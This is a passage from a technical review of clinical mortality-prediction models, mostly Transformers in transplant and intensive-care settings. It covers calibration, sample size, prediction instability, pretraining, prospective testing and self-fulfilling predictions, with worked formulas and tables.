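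Liu compared Platt scaling and isotonic regression on decision-tree models trained with SMOTE. Platt scaling did better on the four datasets with 34 to 1,586 positive cases, and isotonic regression did better on the fifth, which had 1,915. None of these datasets came from intensive care, and the study didn't include neural networks.

Isotonic regression can weaken the ranking because it can assign the same risk to patients whose original scores differed. For the Transformer that used clinical notes, it reduced the Brier score from 0.105 to 0.072 and moved the calibration intercept to −0.12, but the AUPRC fell from 0.526 to 0.473. The researchers chose and fitted the method on 2,435 validation stays, of which about 270 ended in death. For the LSTM, whose probabilities were better to begin with, the same method left the Brier score at 0.075 and still lowered the AUPRC, so recalibrating a model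 that doesn't need it can do slight harm.

All three methods need patients the model didn't see in training, because its predictions for its training patients look better than they are. It also matters where those patients come from. Uddin and colleagues trained their graph model on balanced batches, and its uncorrected Brier score in eICU was 0.174, worse than the 0.105 from giving every patient the average risk. They then fitted Platt scaling on 3,037 MIMIC-IV stays, including 399 deaths, and no eICU data. This lowered the Brier score in eICU to 0.088.

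The correction worked less well in eICU, where the slope was 0.72, than on the MIMIC-IV test sets from Boston, where it was between 0.90 and 0.98. The predicted number of deaths in eICU was about right (intercept −0.08), but the individual predictions were too extreme. Gradient boosting had a better slope there (0.84) but a worse intercept (−0.40), so its main error was in the predicted number of deaths. A new hospital could fix most of that error with an intercept-only update, but fixing the overly extreme predictions would require Platt scaling and data on more local deaths.

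### A surgical model that failed in Boston

Zhang, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *Perioperative nutrition-related laboratory profiles predict outcomes after digestive procedures*, measured a much larger failure. Their model predicts death within a year of a digestive procedure in patients with gastrointestinal cancer. It is a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, not a Transformer. Its inputs are age, sex, cancer type, 17 blood tests and four indices calculated from those tests. They developed it on INSPIRE, a database of surgical patients, and tested it unchanged on 8,456 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV.

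In INSPIRE, death followed 7.8% of operations within a year, and the model's AUROC on held-out patients was 0.815. In MIMIC-IV, death followed 44.9% of admissions within a year, and the AUROC was 0.676. The model predicted about 2,120 deaths in MIMIC-IV, but 3,800 occurred, 1.79 times as many. The calibration slope was 0.287, far below the ideal of 1. Both errors are visible when the admissions are divided into thirds by predicted risk.

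| Third of MIMIC-IV admissions | Median predicted risk | Died within a year |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest risk | 4.1% | 29.0% |
| Middle | 13.9% | 42.4% |
| Highest risk | 49.6% | 63.4% |

The predicted odds of death in the highest third were 23 times those in the lowest, but the actual odds were about four times as high. A doctor who reassured a patient in the lowest third would have greatly underestimated the risk.

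Adjusting for the death rate alone would not have corrected the model's calibration. The difference between death rates of 7.8% and 44.9% is 2.27 on the log-odds scale, but the best intercept-only update was 1.40. The model had already given the Boston patients higher risks, averaging about 25%, because their age, cancers and blood results were different. Shifting by the full 2.27 would have counted part of the difference in risk twice, and neither shift would have changed the calibration slope.

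Zhang, Hui and colleagues then recalibrated the model within MIMIC-IV, each time fitting the correction on some patients and testing it on others. The Brier score improved from 0.277 to 0.227. Predicting the average risk for every patient would have scored 0.247, so the original model did worse than that baseline and the recalibrated model did slightly better. Recalibration hardly changed how the model ranked patients by risk. With an AUROC of 0.68, even well-calibrated predictions can't separate most of the patients who will die from those who won't.

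The direction of the error also depended on the outcome, so a hospital can't assume that an outside model will err the same way for all of them. A similar model for death in hospital predicted too many deaths in MIMIC-IV instead of too few, with 0.56 deaths observed for each one expected.

The study also clearly shows balancing doing harm within the original hospital. One version of the one-year model gave deaths more weight in training, which has much the same effect as balanced sampling. It had an AUROC of 0.856 and a Brier score of 0.156, compared with 0.855 and 0.061 for a version without the weights.

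### How often studies report calibration

There seems to be no count of how many Transformer studies of mortality report calibration, but reviews of AI models in general suggest that about half do. Mazza, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, reviewed 75 studies of intensive-care patients with sepsis. Of these, 38 reported calibration and 37 assessed clinical usefulness, for example with a decision curve. The reviewers could extract an AUROC or concordance index from 64.

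The figure of 38 is generous because it includes studies that only described their calibration in words or relied on the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which checks whether the gap between predicted and observed deaths is larger than chance would explain. A small study can pass this test because it has too few deaths to detect a problem. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Models Versus Conventional Scoring Systems* found similar inconsistency. Some of the studies it reviewed gave numerical measures, others gave only a plot, and three gave nothing.

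Researchers following TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline published in 2024, should report calibration as well as ranking. If they balanced their training data, they should also explain why and how, and describe any recalibration that followed. These requirements cover only disclosure, so a study of a badly calibrated model can meet them.

Compliance with the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline has been low. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* found that 22 machine-learning studies met an average of 28% of its requirements. Studies using conventional statistics met 38% of the requirements in the older TRIPOD guideline, which has a different checklist. Many of the machine-learning studies predate TRIPOD+AI, so their low figure partly reflects requirements that didn't yet exist.

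## Small samples and unstable comparisons

A study can follow every reporting rule and still be too small to show which of two models is better. The number of patients who died or lost a graft usually limits the comparison, even if the study includes many other patients.

### Why deaths count more than patients

The Toronto liver data used by Gao and colleagues included 179 graft failures among 3,356 recipients. AUROC compares each recipient whose graft failed with each whose graft did not, which gives about 569,000 pairs. That number overstates the amount of evidence because the pairs all reuse the same 179 patients. Unusual blood results in ten of these patients would affect more than 30,000 pairs.

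In 1982, Hanley and McNeil published a formula for the standard error of an AUROC, the typical size of its chance error. For an AUROC of A, with d patients who had the event and s who didn't:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (d − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (s − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (d × s)}

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) estimates how often two random patients with the event both get a higher risk than one without it. Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A) estimates how often one patient with the event gets a higher risk than two without it. For an AUROC of 0.80 in Toronto, Q₁ is 0.667, Q₂ is 0.711 and A² is 0.64:

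SE = √[(0.16 + 4.7 + 225.8) / 568,683] = 0.020

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, or about ±0.04. A measured AUROC of 0.80 could therefore reflect a true value from 0.76 to 0.84. Many reported gains of one model over another are smaller than that.

Doubling the number of failures would lower the standard error from 0.0201 to 0.014, while doubling the number of recipients without a failure would lower it only to 0.0200. The formula is approximate here because it counts censored recipients as survivors.

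The table shows the formula's results for the test sets of Gao and colleagues (SRTR and UHN) and Yan and colleagues (the three intensive-care databases), assuming an AUROC of 0.80 for each test set.

| Data | Patients | Events | Events in the test set | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRTR | 82,959 | 5,259 graft failures | About 790 | ±0.019 |
| UHN | 3,356 | 179 graft failures | 179 | ±0.039 |
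| MIMIC-IV | 9,433 | 1,809 deaths | About 360 | ±0.029 |
| MIMIC-III | 6,279 | 1,235 deaths | 1,235 | ±0.016 |
| eICU | 6,464 | 613 deaths | 613 | ±0.022 |

The MIMIC-III and eICU groups are almost the same size, but eICU has half as many deaths and a margin nearly 40% wider.

The effect also shows up in repeated experiments. *SLICES* (Ill, Proios and colleagues, 2026) trained a small Transformer on MIMIC-IV to predict death in hospital and death on the second day from the first 24 hours of a stay. Both test sets contained about 11,150 stays, with about 1,310 deaths in hospital but only 185 on the second day. Over five runs with different random splits, the standard deviation of the AUPRC was 0.008 for death in hospital and 0.032 for death on the second day.

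Dividing a test set into subgroups makes the problem worse. Gao and colleagues reported results for 11 US regions, which leaves an average of about 70 graft failures per region. The Transformer's concordance index was 0.842 in one region, with an interval of 0.831 to 0.853, and 0.829 in another, with an interval of 0.695 to 0.854. The second interval is lopsided, probably because some random resamples had hardly any failures in some follow-up periods. The Transformer scored higher than the Cox model in six regions, lower in four and the same in one, which is about the split expected by chance.

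### Comparing two models on the same patients

Two models tested on the same patients share much of their luck. If the patients who died were unusually easy to identify, both AUROCs would be too high, but the difference between them might still be accurate. The standard error of the difference is:

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r × SE₁ × SE₂)

The margin of error for the difference between two models depends on r, the correlation between their chance errors. If each model's standard error is 0.020, the margin is ±0.055 when r = 0 and ±0.018 when r = 0.9. A gap of 0.03 would be inconclusive in the first case and convincing in the second.

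Overlapping confidence intervals don't show that two models are equally good. A paired test accounts for the correlation between their AUROCs when both are tested on the same patients. One way to run it is to draw a random sample of the test patients with replacement, calculate both AUROCs and the difference between them, and repeat this about a thousand times. Uddin and colleagues' data included enough deaths to confirm AUROC differences of about 0.01 between gradient boosting and their graph model.

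The Cox model's lead over the Transformer in Toronto is unlikely to be due to chance. The reported interval for the Cox model is less than half as wide as the Hanley–McNeil formula would give, possibly because the reported index averages 16 values, or because the resampling drew single visits instead of whole patients, which would make the interval too narrow. But even with the formula's wider intervals and no allowance for pairing, the gap of 0.071 is about 2.6 standard errors.

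### How many patients a model needs

Training also requires enough deaths. *Developing clinical prediction models when adhering to minimum sample size recommendations* describes three criteria for logistic regression, which Riley and colleagues developed. One of them limits overfitting:

n = p / ((S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S))

Here n is the number of patients, p is the number of weights to estimate, and R² measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model is likely to explain. S is the expected shrinkage factor, usually 0.9, which means that the fitted weights are about 10% too large for new patients. With 30 weights and an R² of 0.1:

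n = 30 / (−0.1 × ln(1 − 0.1/0.9)) = 30 / 0.01178 ≈ 2,550

If 7% of patients die, 2,550 patients include about 180 deaths, or six per weight. At that death rate, even perfect predictions would reach only about 0.4 on this version of R², so an R² of 0.1 is about a quarter of the maximum.

The other two criteria limit how much the model's fit is overstated and require a precise estimate of the overall death rate. Researchers should use the largest of the three sample sizes. *Sample size requirements are not being considered in studies developing prediction models*, a systematic review, gives an example with 19 weights, an event rate of 18.5% and an R² of 0.356. The overfitting criterion requires 378 patients, but the criterion for the model's fit requires 488, including 91 with the event.

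These figures are minimums. The required number of patients falls when the expected R² is higher, and is about 740 for 30 weights and an R² of 0.3. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models*, a simulation study, reports that the calculated minimum can be too low for models that separate the two groups very well.

The formula doesn't work for a Transformer. Ill and colleagues used a small encoder with 159,808 weights. With the same S and R², the formula would require 13.6 million patients, yet the model learned useful patterns from about 52,000 stays. In regression, each weight can vary independently to fit the data, whereas a Transformer's weights depend heavily on one another, and methods such as early stopping restrict them further. Counting the 84 input variables instead of the weights would ignore the many ways a Transformer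 can combine those variables.

Learning curves are a practical alternative. Researchers train the model on increasing shares of the data and test each version on the same patients. In predicting in-hospital death in MIMIC-IV, the Transformer in *SLICES* had an AUPRC of 0.439 when trained on about 520 stays with 66 deaths, and 0.565 when trained on a hundred times as many stays. If the curve is still rising at the largest size, more data would probably help. A flat curve suggests that the hospital needs different measurements or a different model.

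### Unstable predictions for individual patients

A learning curve shows average performance, which can be steady while the predicted risk for one patient varies widely. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, trained each of their models 100 times and applied every version to the same 10,000 patients. For each patient, they measured the width of the range containing the middle 95% of the 100 predicted risks.

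They also calculated how often two versions put a patient's risk on opposite sides of a decision threshold. If 70 of 100 versions put it above the threshold and 30 put it below, this happens in 70 × 30 = 2,100 of the 4,950 possible pairs, or 42%.

The table shows the width of the range for simulated patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Neural network with two hidden layers |
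|---|---|---|
| 500 different patients each time | 26 percentage points | 49 percentage points |
| 5,000 different patients each time | 8 percentage points | 15 percentage points |
| The same 500 patients each time | 0 | 14 percentage points |

With 5,000 patients, the two models had almost the same average error (log loss of 0.518 and 0.519), so the usual measures would not have revealed the difference in stability. In the last row, only the random seed changed. For these simulated patients, this had a much smaller effect than changing the training patients (14 points compared with 49), although Miller and Blume describe the two effects as comparable. Even so, 14 points is large enough to matter to a doctor.

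The same pattern appeared in data on heart attack patients, of whom 7% died within 30 days. The neural network's predictions varied more than those of logistic regression, mainly for patients at high risk. Much of this variation didn't change the decision, because the decision threshold was a predicted risk of only 7%. It would change more decisions in a unit that reserves its last bed for patients with a predicted risk above 50%.

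Miller and Blume did not test Transformers, but the problem also affects other networks that use health records. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022), Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues repeatedly trained the same models on the same outpatient data. Overall performance stayed stable, but the results for individual patients changed significantly. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes two LSTMs for predicting kidney injury that differed only in their random seed. When the researchers altered the time of day and the laboratory orders in the records, each LSTM changed its classification for a largely different set of cases.

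Averaging several trained copies of a model reduces the variation due to the random seed. With five copies, the spread falls to about 45% of its original size (1/√5). The variation due to having few training patients remains, because all five copies learn from the same patients.

### Seeds, splits and hospitals

A standard deviation across runs is useful only if readers know what changed between them. Ill and colleagues changed both the seed and the division of patients into training and test sets. They used the same five divisions for every model, so they could compare models run by run. Because five runs are too few for a precise estimate and share many patients, they present their comparisons as descriptive and do not test for statistical significance.

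Repeated splits also can't show how much results vary between hospitals. An interval calculated from Toronto patients describes the uncertainty in the Toronto result, and a test in a second Canadian hospital could give a result well outside it. Estimating the variation between hospitals requires many hospitals, each with enough deaths.

Adding hospitals to the training data can also help in a way that adding patients from the same hospital does not. *Physiological Trajectories and Observation Patterns in ICU Mortality Prediction* (2026) examined whether models benefit from information about when and how often staff take measurements. Models trained at a single institution did not clearly benefit when tested on data from many institutions. Models trained on eICU, which covers many hospitals, still benefited when tested on data from Boston, even after the researchers cut the training group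 to the size of a single-hospital dataset.

### The cost of discarding survivors

Discarding survivors from a test set, as Luo and colleagues did in their lung study, reduces precision surprisingly little. If Gao and colleagues had kept only 179 of the 3,177 Toronto recipients without a failure, the margin of error for an AUROC of 0.80 would have grown from ±0.039 to ±0.046.

The harm is probably greater in training. A model trained on 179 failures and 179 other recipients gets few examples of harmless abnormalities, such as a brief rise in liver enzymes that settles without treatment, so it may treat them as warning signs.

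Yan and colleagues also balanced their training batches, but reshuffled the patients after every pass through the data. About 1,450 of the training patients died, so each pass would leave out roughly 4,650 survivors, though not the same ones every time.

Ill and colleagues kept every patient and weighted each death by the square root of the ratio of survivors to deaths. At a death rate of 11.7%, there are about 7.5 survivors for each death, so each death counts as much as 2.7 survivors. This should inflate the predicted odds of death by about the same factor, so the probabilities still need correcting.

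### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose ten models all have a true AUROC of 0.80. Each measured value has a standard error of 0.020, and the errors have a correlation of 0.9 because the models are tested on the same patients. The highest measured AUROC of the ten would be about 0.01 too high on average, by chance alone. This error is as large as many of the advantages reported for one model over another in intensive-care studies.

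The bias is larger when researchers also use the test patients to adjust the models. Yan and colleagues stopped training when results on a held-out 20% of MIMIC-IV patients no longer improved, then reported the Informer's AUROC of 0.95 on those same patients, which makes the figure too high, though it is unclear by how much. Luck may also help explain why another model came first in eICU.

Gao and colleagues avoided this by leaving their test patients untouched until they had finished developing the models. When researchers can't do that, they can at least report how often they used the test data. *ICare-DT* (2026), which describes a model that continuously forecasts the course of intensive-care patients, reports that 21 earlier rounds of experiments had used the MIMIC-III test set. Its main results therefore exclude that database.

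A single figure can also leave out much of what the disclosed results show. Three versions trained on eICU had AUROCs between 0.762 and 0.808 for death in hospital in MIMIC-III, depending on the seed and on whether they predicted at 6, 12, 24 or 48 hours into the stay. Fine-tuning on more MIMIC-III patients improved the ranking of patients by risk, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.059 to 0.078.

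Ill and colleagues also saw test results during development, which helped them find a serious mistake. Every model had an AUROC above 0.97 for kidney injury because the outcome overlapped with the input period. They corrected the error and reran the study. They also found that changing the learning rate or the share of hidden data moved the average AUPRC by at most 0.020, which is small but ten times their best model's lead of 0.002 for death in hospital in MIMIC-IV.

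### Does pretraining make up for few deaths?

Pretraining should help small hospitals because it can use stays from other hospitals, whatever their outcome. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* tested this with the Bi-Axial Transformer, which applies attention across time and variables. The researchers pretrained it on two of three databases (MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and eICU) with a two-hour forecasting task like the one used for STraTS. They then fine-tuned it on 100 to about 9,500 stays from the third to predict in-hospital death from the first 24 hours of data.

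The table shows AUROCs averaged over five random training samples, with approximate numbers of deaths calculated from each database's death rate.

| Third database | Training stays | Deaths | Pretrained, all weights fine-tuned | Pretrained, only output layer trained | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 100 | 12 | 0.409 | 0.661 | 0.574 |
| | 500 | 60 | 0.353 | 0.721 | 0.726 |
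| | 1,000 | 119 | 0.783 | 0.750 | 0.744 |
| | 5,000 | 595 | 0.812 | 0.788 | 0.798 |
| | 9,000 | 1,071 | 0.825 | 0.800 | 0.811 |
| eICU | 100 | 6 | 0.479 | 0.641 | 0.655 |
| | 500 | 28 | 0.778 | 0.717 | 0.728 |
| | 1,000 | 55 | 0.814 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
| | 5,000 | 275 | 0.843 | 0.779 | 0.823 |
| | 9,000 | 495 | 0.849 | 0.788 | 0.834 |

With 1,000 stays, pretraining and full fine-tuning raised the AUROC by 0.040 in MIMIC-III and 0.057 in eICU. With 9,000 stays, the gain was 0.014 in both. In MIMIC-IV, the gain was only 0.010 with 1,000 stays and 0.006 with 9,000. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit came below 5,000 stays.

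Full fine-tuning could fail completely with the smallest samples. In MIMIC-III, the AUROC was below 0.5 with 100 and 500 stays, so the model ranked patients worse than guessing would. The results barely differed between the five samples, which suggests that fine-tuning had hardly changed the model. The researchers used a much lower learning rate for MIMIC-III than for the other databases, so better settings might have prevented the failure.

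The researchers removed patients who appeared in both MIMIC databases, but when they held out one database, the model had still trained on data from the same hospital in the other. Only the eICU test used entirely new hospitals, and the AUROC gain with 1,000 stays was largest there. The standard deviations cover only part of the uncertainty. In MIMIC-III they fall to zero at the largest sample size, where all five samples contain the same patients, so they don't reflect changes in the seed or the test patients.

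The study also did not test boosted trees or recurrent models. The only other comparison model was a plain Transformer, which reached just 0.711 in eICU with 9,000 stays. A small hospital would need to know whether the pretrained model is better than gradient boosting trained on the same 1,000 stays.

*SLICES* includes these rivals, but only with the full training data. Ill and colleagues compared three pretraining methods. The most successful hid half of the hours in each record and trained the Transformer to reconstruct the missing measurements. The table shows how much this method raised the AUPRC for death in hospital over the same Transformer without pretraining.

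| Share of training outcomes used | Deaths, eICU | Gain, eICU | Deaths, MIMIC-IV | Gain, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82 | 0.029 | 66 | 0.008 |
| 5% | 418 | 0.032 | 300 | 0.021 |
| 10% | 849 | 0.022 | 617 | 0.014 |
| 25% | 2,087 | 0.024 | 1,529 | 0.017 |
| 50% | 4,193 | 0.020 | 3,071 | 0.015 |
| 100% | About 8,400 | 0.021 | About 6,100 | 0.014 |

Pretraining helped at every size, but the gain did not shrink steadily as the number of deaths grew. The gain with 66 deaths in MIMIC-IV is uncertain, because its standard deviation across runs was 0.021. For death on the second day in MIMIC-IV, pretraining raised the AUPRC by 0.026 with 37 deaths but lowered it with 80, 203 and 411.

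These small samples differ from a small hospital's data because the model had first learned from all the training stays in the same database, and the researchers withheld only the outcomes. A real hospital with 50,000 stays would rarely have just 500 known outcomes. Pretraining on the other database is closer to real use. With all outcomes available for fine-tuning, this raised the AUPRC by 0.007 in MIMIC-IV and 0.011 in eICU compared with no pretraining.

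The advantage over other kinds of model was also small. With the full data, the pretrained Transformer had an AUPRC of 0.579 for predicting in-hospital death in MIMIC-IV, while XGBoost and GRU-D both reached 0.577. GRU-D was better at predicting death on the second day in both databases.

### Pretraining across many hospitals

Some researchers have pretrained models on data from many more hospitals. *A Foundation Model for Intensive Care* describes ICareFM, which was trained on 650,000 stays in the United States, Europe and China. Its developers report that it outperformed conventional machine learning and earlier pretrained models, including in hospitals outside its training data.

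*Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) tested whether hospitals can pretrain a model together without pooling their records. In federated training, each hospital trains on its own patients and shares only the model's weights. The study covered 122,251 intensive-care hospitalisations in three health systems and 12 prediction tasks. When the researchers moved models trained in one system to another, the pretrained models' AUROC fell by an average of 0.025, compared with 0.079 for LightGBM.

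However, training on all three systems was only modestly better than training on a complete local dataset, and it helped most when local data were limited. Similarly, in *A multi-center study on the adaptability of a shared foundation model*, a model pretrained at Stanford and adapted to a children's hospital in Toronto and to MIMIC matched gradient boosting trained on all the local data. The benefit was greatest when few local outcomes were available. *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* compared data from Dresden and Boston and found that locally trained models generally did better than those using outside data once there were enough local patients.

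The amount of local data can also change which pretrained model is best. *LLM4EHR* (2026) compares models pretrained on MIMIC-IV, then adapted to another intensive-care dataset to predict death in hospital. LLM4EHR ranked patients less well than another model, SimMTM, in tests with fewer than five labelled examples, but better in tests with more.

*CAIM Impromptu Talk by Moritz Fuchs* (2026) describes a more practical measure, "local patient equivalence", used in the evaluation of ICareFM at a German hospital. It is the number of local patients with known outcomes that a hospital's own model needs to match the pretrained one.

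In eICU, the pretrained Bi-Axial Transformer reached an AUROC of 0.814 with 1,000 local stays, while the version without pretraining needed about 3,000 to reach 0.812. Pretraining replaced about 2,000 stays, which a unit with 500 stays a year would take four years to collect. The reduction could be much smaller for a unit that would otherwise use gradient boosting, if boosted trees need fewer stays than a Transformer without pretraining to reach the same AUROC.

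## Prospective testing and the effects of acting on a prediction

Almost all the studies described so far tested models on patients whose outcomes were already on record. A prospective test applies a finished model to new patients as their data arrive. In a silent test, the software stores its predictions where staff can't see them. In live use, staff see the predictions and may act on them. A trial compares patients whose doctors have the model with patients whose doctors don't.

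There appear to be no published results from a trial or silent test of a Transformer encoder that predicts death in transplant or intensive-care patients. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested ALFIA only on existing databases. Researchers in Toronto did try to bring such a model into clinical use.

### The Toronto liver model after 2021

In April 2021, UHN announced that the team behind Nitski and colleagues' Transformer planned to share it with clinicians worldwide as software or a mobile app (UHN, 2021). By 2024 the plan was a dashboard showing estimates from DynaComp, the group's later risk calculator. According to the *Proceedings of the 2024 Transplant AI Symposium*, doctors could adjust a patient's treatment and see at the next visit whether the estimates had changed.

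The model doesn't seem to have reached routine use. Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues (2026) report in *Third annual transplant AI symposium* that deployment "proved challenging" and was associated with "hallucinatory predictions", but they give no examples. The term usually describes false statements by a language model, so here it probably means risk estimates that made no sense for the patient. Testing on past Toronto patients, which gave an AUROC of 0.807, had not revealed this problem.

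The team then narrowed the tool to cardiovascular risk. The new model, LT-CVD, estimates the risk of a major cardiovascular event within ten years. The estimate appears in the hospital's electronic record system with the main risk factors and treatment recommendations. In a pilot with 65 patients, doctors acted to manage the risk in 57% of cases, compared with 32% before the pilot. Ramesh and colleagues give the pilot's length as seven weeks in one passage and four months in another.

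With 65 patients, the margin of error on the 57% is about 12 percentage points. The pilot also had no control group, and doctors who know that colleagues are studying their decisions may act more often anyway. The pilot measured what doctors did but did not measure whether fewer patients had heart attacks.

The same group ran a silent test of DynaMELD on 382 liver transplant candidates at UHN between June 2022 and December 2024. DynaMELD is a deep-learning score that predicts death or removal from the waiting list within 90 days. Its concordance index was 0.5% higher than that of MELD 3.0. A group of 382 is far too small to establish such a small difference, so the evidence for it probably comes from the US development data, which covered more than 53,000 patients.

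The group's widest live test now involves a panel of language models, each assigned the role of a member of the committee that decides who joins the waiting list, such as a cardiologist or a social worker. Language models are also Transformers, but this system assesses candidates for surgery and doesn't track a patient's risk over time. The University of Toronto Department of Medicine's *Advancing liver transplant medicine through artificial intelligence* lists test sites in the United States, Singapore, India, Saudi Arabia and Australia. The test is meant to measure how well the panel's decisions match those of the human committee. High agreement wouldn't show that patients live longer, and a panel that always agreed with the committee wouldn't change any decisions.

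### Prospective data from intensive care

*APRICOT-Mamba* (Contreras, Silva and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a prospective test of a Transformer in intensive care. Its main model uses Mamba, a newer type of network that processes long sequences more efficiently than attention does. The study also includes a Transformer version with the same inputs, for comparison. Every four hours, the models predict whether a patient will die, leave the unit, or need life support in the next four hours.

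The researchers collected data day by day from 215 patients at the University of Florida between 2021 and 2023. The Mamba version had an AUROC of 0.99 for death, compared with 0.80 for SOFA. But only about ten of the 369 admissions (2.7%) ended in death. At a threshold where one alarm in three was correct, the model identified 88% of the patients who died, compared with 73% for SOFA, a difference of one or two people. Staff can also often tell when a patient is going to die within four hours.

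Patients or their representatives had to consent, and the study excluded anyone who died within 24 hours of recruitment. Contreras and colleagues suspect less severely ill patients were more willing to take part. The researchers assembled the dataset after the collection period ended, so the test gives little evidence of how the model would run on a ward. They write that real-time deployment and larger groups of patients are still needed.

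### A hospital mortality model in daily use

*Development, implementation, and prospective validation of a model to predict 60-day end-of-life* is a better example of prospective evidence. The model, which is not a Transformer, estimates at admission whether an adult is near the end of life, so that staff can offer supportive care. It first ran silently for 12 weeks in 2018. A hospital doctor reviewed 95 patients and expected 74 of them to benefit from supportive care, which many were not yet receiving. The model then ran live at three sites for nine months.

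| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Admissions detected | 49,785 |
| Admissions with data collected | 48,797 |
| Predictions made | 41,728 |
| Predictions above the alarm threshold | 104 |
| Well-timed alarms | 77 |
| Well-timed alarms followed by death or hospice care | 50 |

About 16% of admissions never got a prediction, a kind of failure that a retrospective study can easily miss. Of the 104 alarms, 27 were badly timed. Eleven of these were for patients admitted for hospice care, five for patients admitted after a transplant, and eleven for visits that the hospital had wrongly recorded as inpatient stays. The study reports that 65% of the well-timed alarms were correct, but only 48% of all alarms were. The model flagged only one patient in 400, so it probably missed many who died.

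Counting hospice care as a correct prediction also means that an alarm can cause the outcome that makes it correct. This happens when a doctor suggests hospice care because of the alarm and the patient accepts. A silent test avoids this by hiding the predictions from doctors. In *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, a children's hospital hid a model's predictions for 1,052 admissions for this reason.

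Silent tests can also reveal changes in the patient population. *An artificial intelligence system for predicting the deterioration of COVID-19 patients* describes a model that ran silently on 375 chest X-rays in May and June 2020. Patients deteriorated within 96 hours of 10.1% of these X-rays, compared with 20.3% in the earlier test data. If nothing else had changed, a model calibrated on the earlier patients would have overestimated the odds of deterioration by a factor of about 2.3.

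### Why accuracy doesn't show benefit

Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients and a model flags 100 of them as high-risk. Fifty flagged patients and ten unflagged patients die. For a yes-or-no flag, the AUROC is the average of the share of deaths the model flagged (50/60 = 0.83) and the share of survivors it did not flag (90/140 = 0.64), which is 0.74.

The hospital then starts to use the flag. If staff decide that flagged patients are beyond help and withhold treatment, 80 of them die. If staff give them better care, 20 die. Unflagged patients get the same treatment as before.

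| Response to the flag | Flagged patients who die | Unflagged patients who die | Total deaths | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 10 | 60 | 0.74 |
| Treatment withheld | 80 | 10 | 90 | 0.85 |
| Better care | 20 | 10 | 30 | 0.60 |

The model would look more accurate if acting on its alarms caused thirty extra deaths among flagged patients, and less accurate if it prevented thirty. The retrospective AUROC of 0.74 is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether using the model will help or harm the hospital's patients. Net benefit can't show this either, because it assumes that acting on a true alarm helps.

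Doctors may also make too little use of a good model. Ramesh and colleagues describe a randomised study of 227 radiologists in which an AI system had a higher AUROC than 78% of them. Seeing the system's results didn't improve the radiologists' accuracy on average, because they gave those results too little weight.

### Self-fulfilling predictions

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) shows when a rise in AUROC indicates harm. In its example, a centre wants to reduce radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer, so it builds an accurate survival model and treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose treatment are those it would have helped. They die earlier, which makes the model's predictions look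 even more accurate.

The mathematical analysis assumes that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and that the model divides patients into two groups. Treatment then changes for only one group, so the change in AUROC shows whether that group's death rate moved towards or away from the other group's.

| Treated before | Treated with the model | If AUROC rises | If AUROC falls |
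|---|---|---|---|
| No one | High-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |
| Everyone | Only high-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| No one | Low-risk patients | Benefit | Harm |
| Everyone | Only low-risk patients | Harm | Benefit |

In some simulations, harmful policies raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects. Real intensive care is more complicated than these simulations because doctors already vary treatment from patient to patient and the mix of patients changes. The table therefore shows why a model should not be judged by its AUROC after deployment, but it cannot be used as a reliable test for harm.

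Calibration can also mislead once staff act on a model's predictions. Suppose the model gives each flagged patient a 50% risk of death, and half of them still die after staff begin to act on the flag. If nothing else has changed, acting on the flag made no difference to how many survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model can stay perfectly calibrated only if treatment stays the same or the changes to it don't affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. That conclusion is too strong for end-of-life care, where stopping a burdensome treatment that doesn't prolong life would spare patients its side effects.

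Hospital records can also contain self-fulfilling predictions from before any model existed. If doctors have long given one group of patients worse care, an accurate model will predict more deaths in that group. Using its predictions to decide who gets a scarce bed would continue the unequal treatment.

### What a trial would require

van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which chance decides which caregivers get the model. Randomising individual patients works less well because a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may start to treat the others differently. Comparing deaths before and after a hospital introduces the model is weaker still, since staffing, drugs and patients may change at the same time.

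Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose a model could reduce deaths in intensive care from 10% to 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, a trial that randomised individual patients would need, in each group:

n = 7.84 × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200

Patients in the same unit tend to have similar outcomes, so a trial that randomises whole units needs this number of patients multiplied by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of patients per unit and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With 500 patients per unit and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 6, and the trial would need about 38,000 patients in 77 units. No transplant centre could do this alone; UHN's liver dataset, for example, contained 3,269 recipients from 28 years.

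A randomised trial can use a model without testing whether the model helps. The *Proceedings of the 2024 Transplant AI Symposium* describe iBox, a score for kidney graft failure that researchers have applied in several randomised trials. In one, they used it to project long-term graft survival for two drug regimens. This use supports iBox as a measure of how well drugs work, but doesn't show that patients do better when their doctors see the score.

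### How allocation rules change the patients

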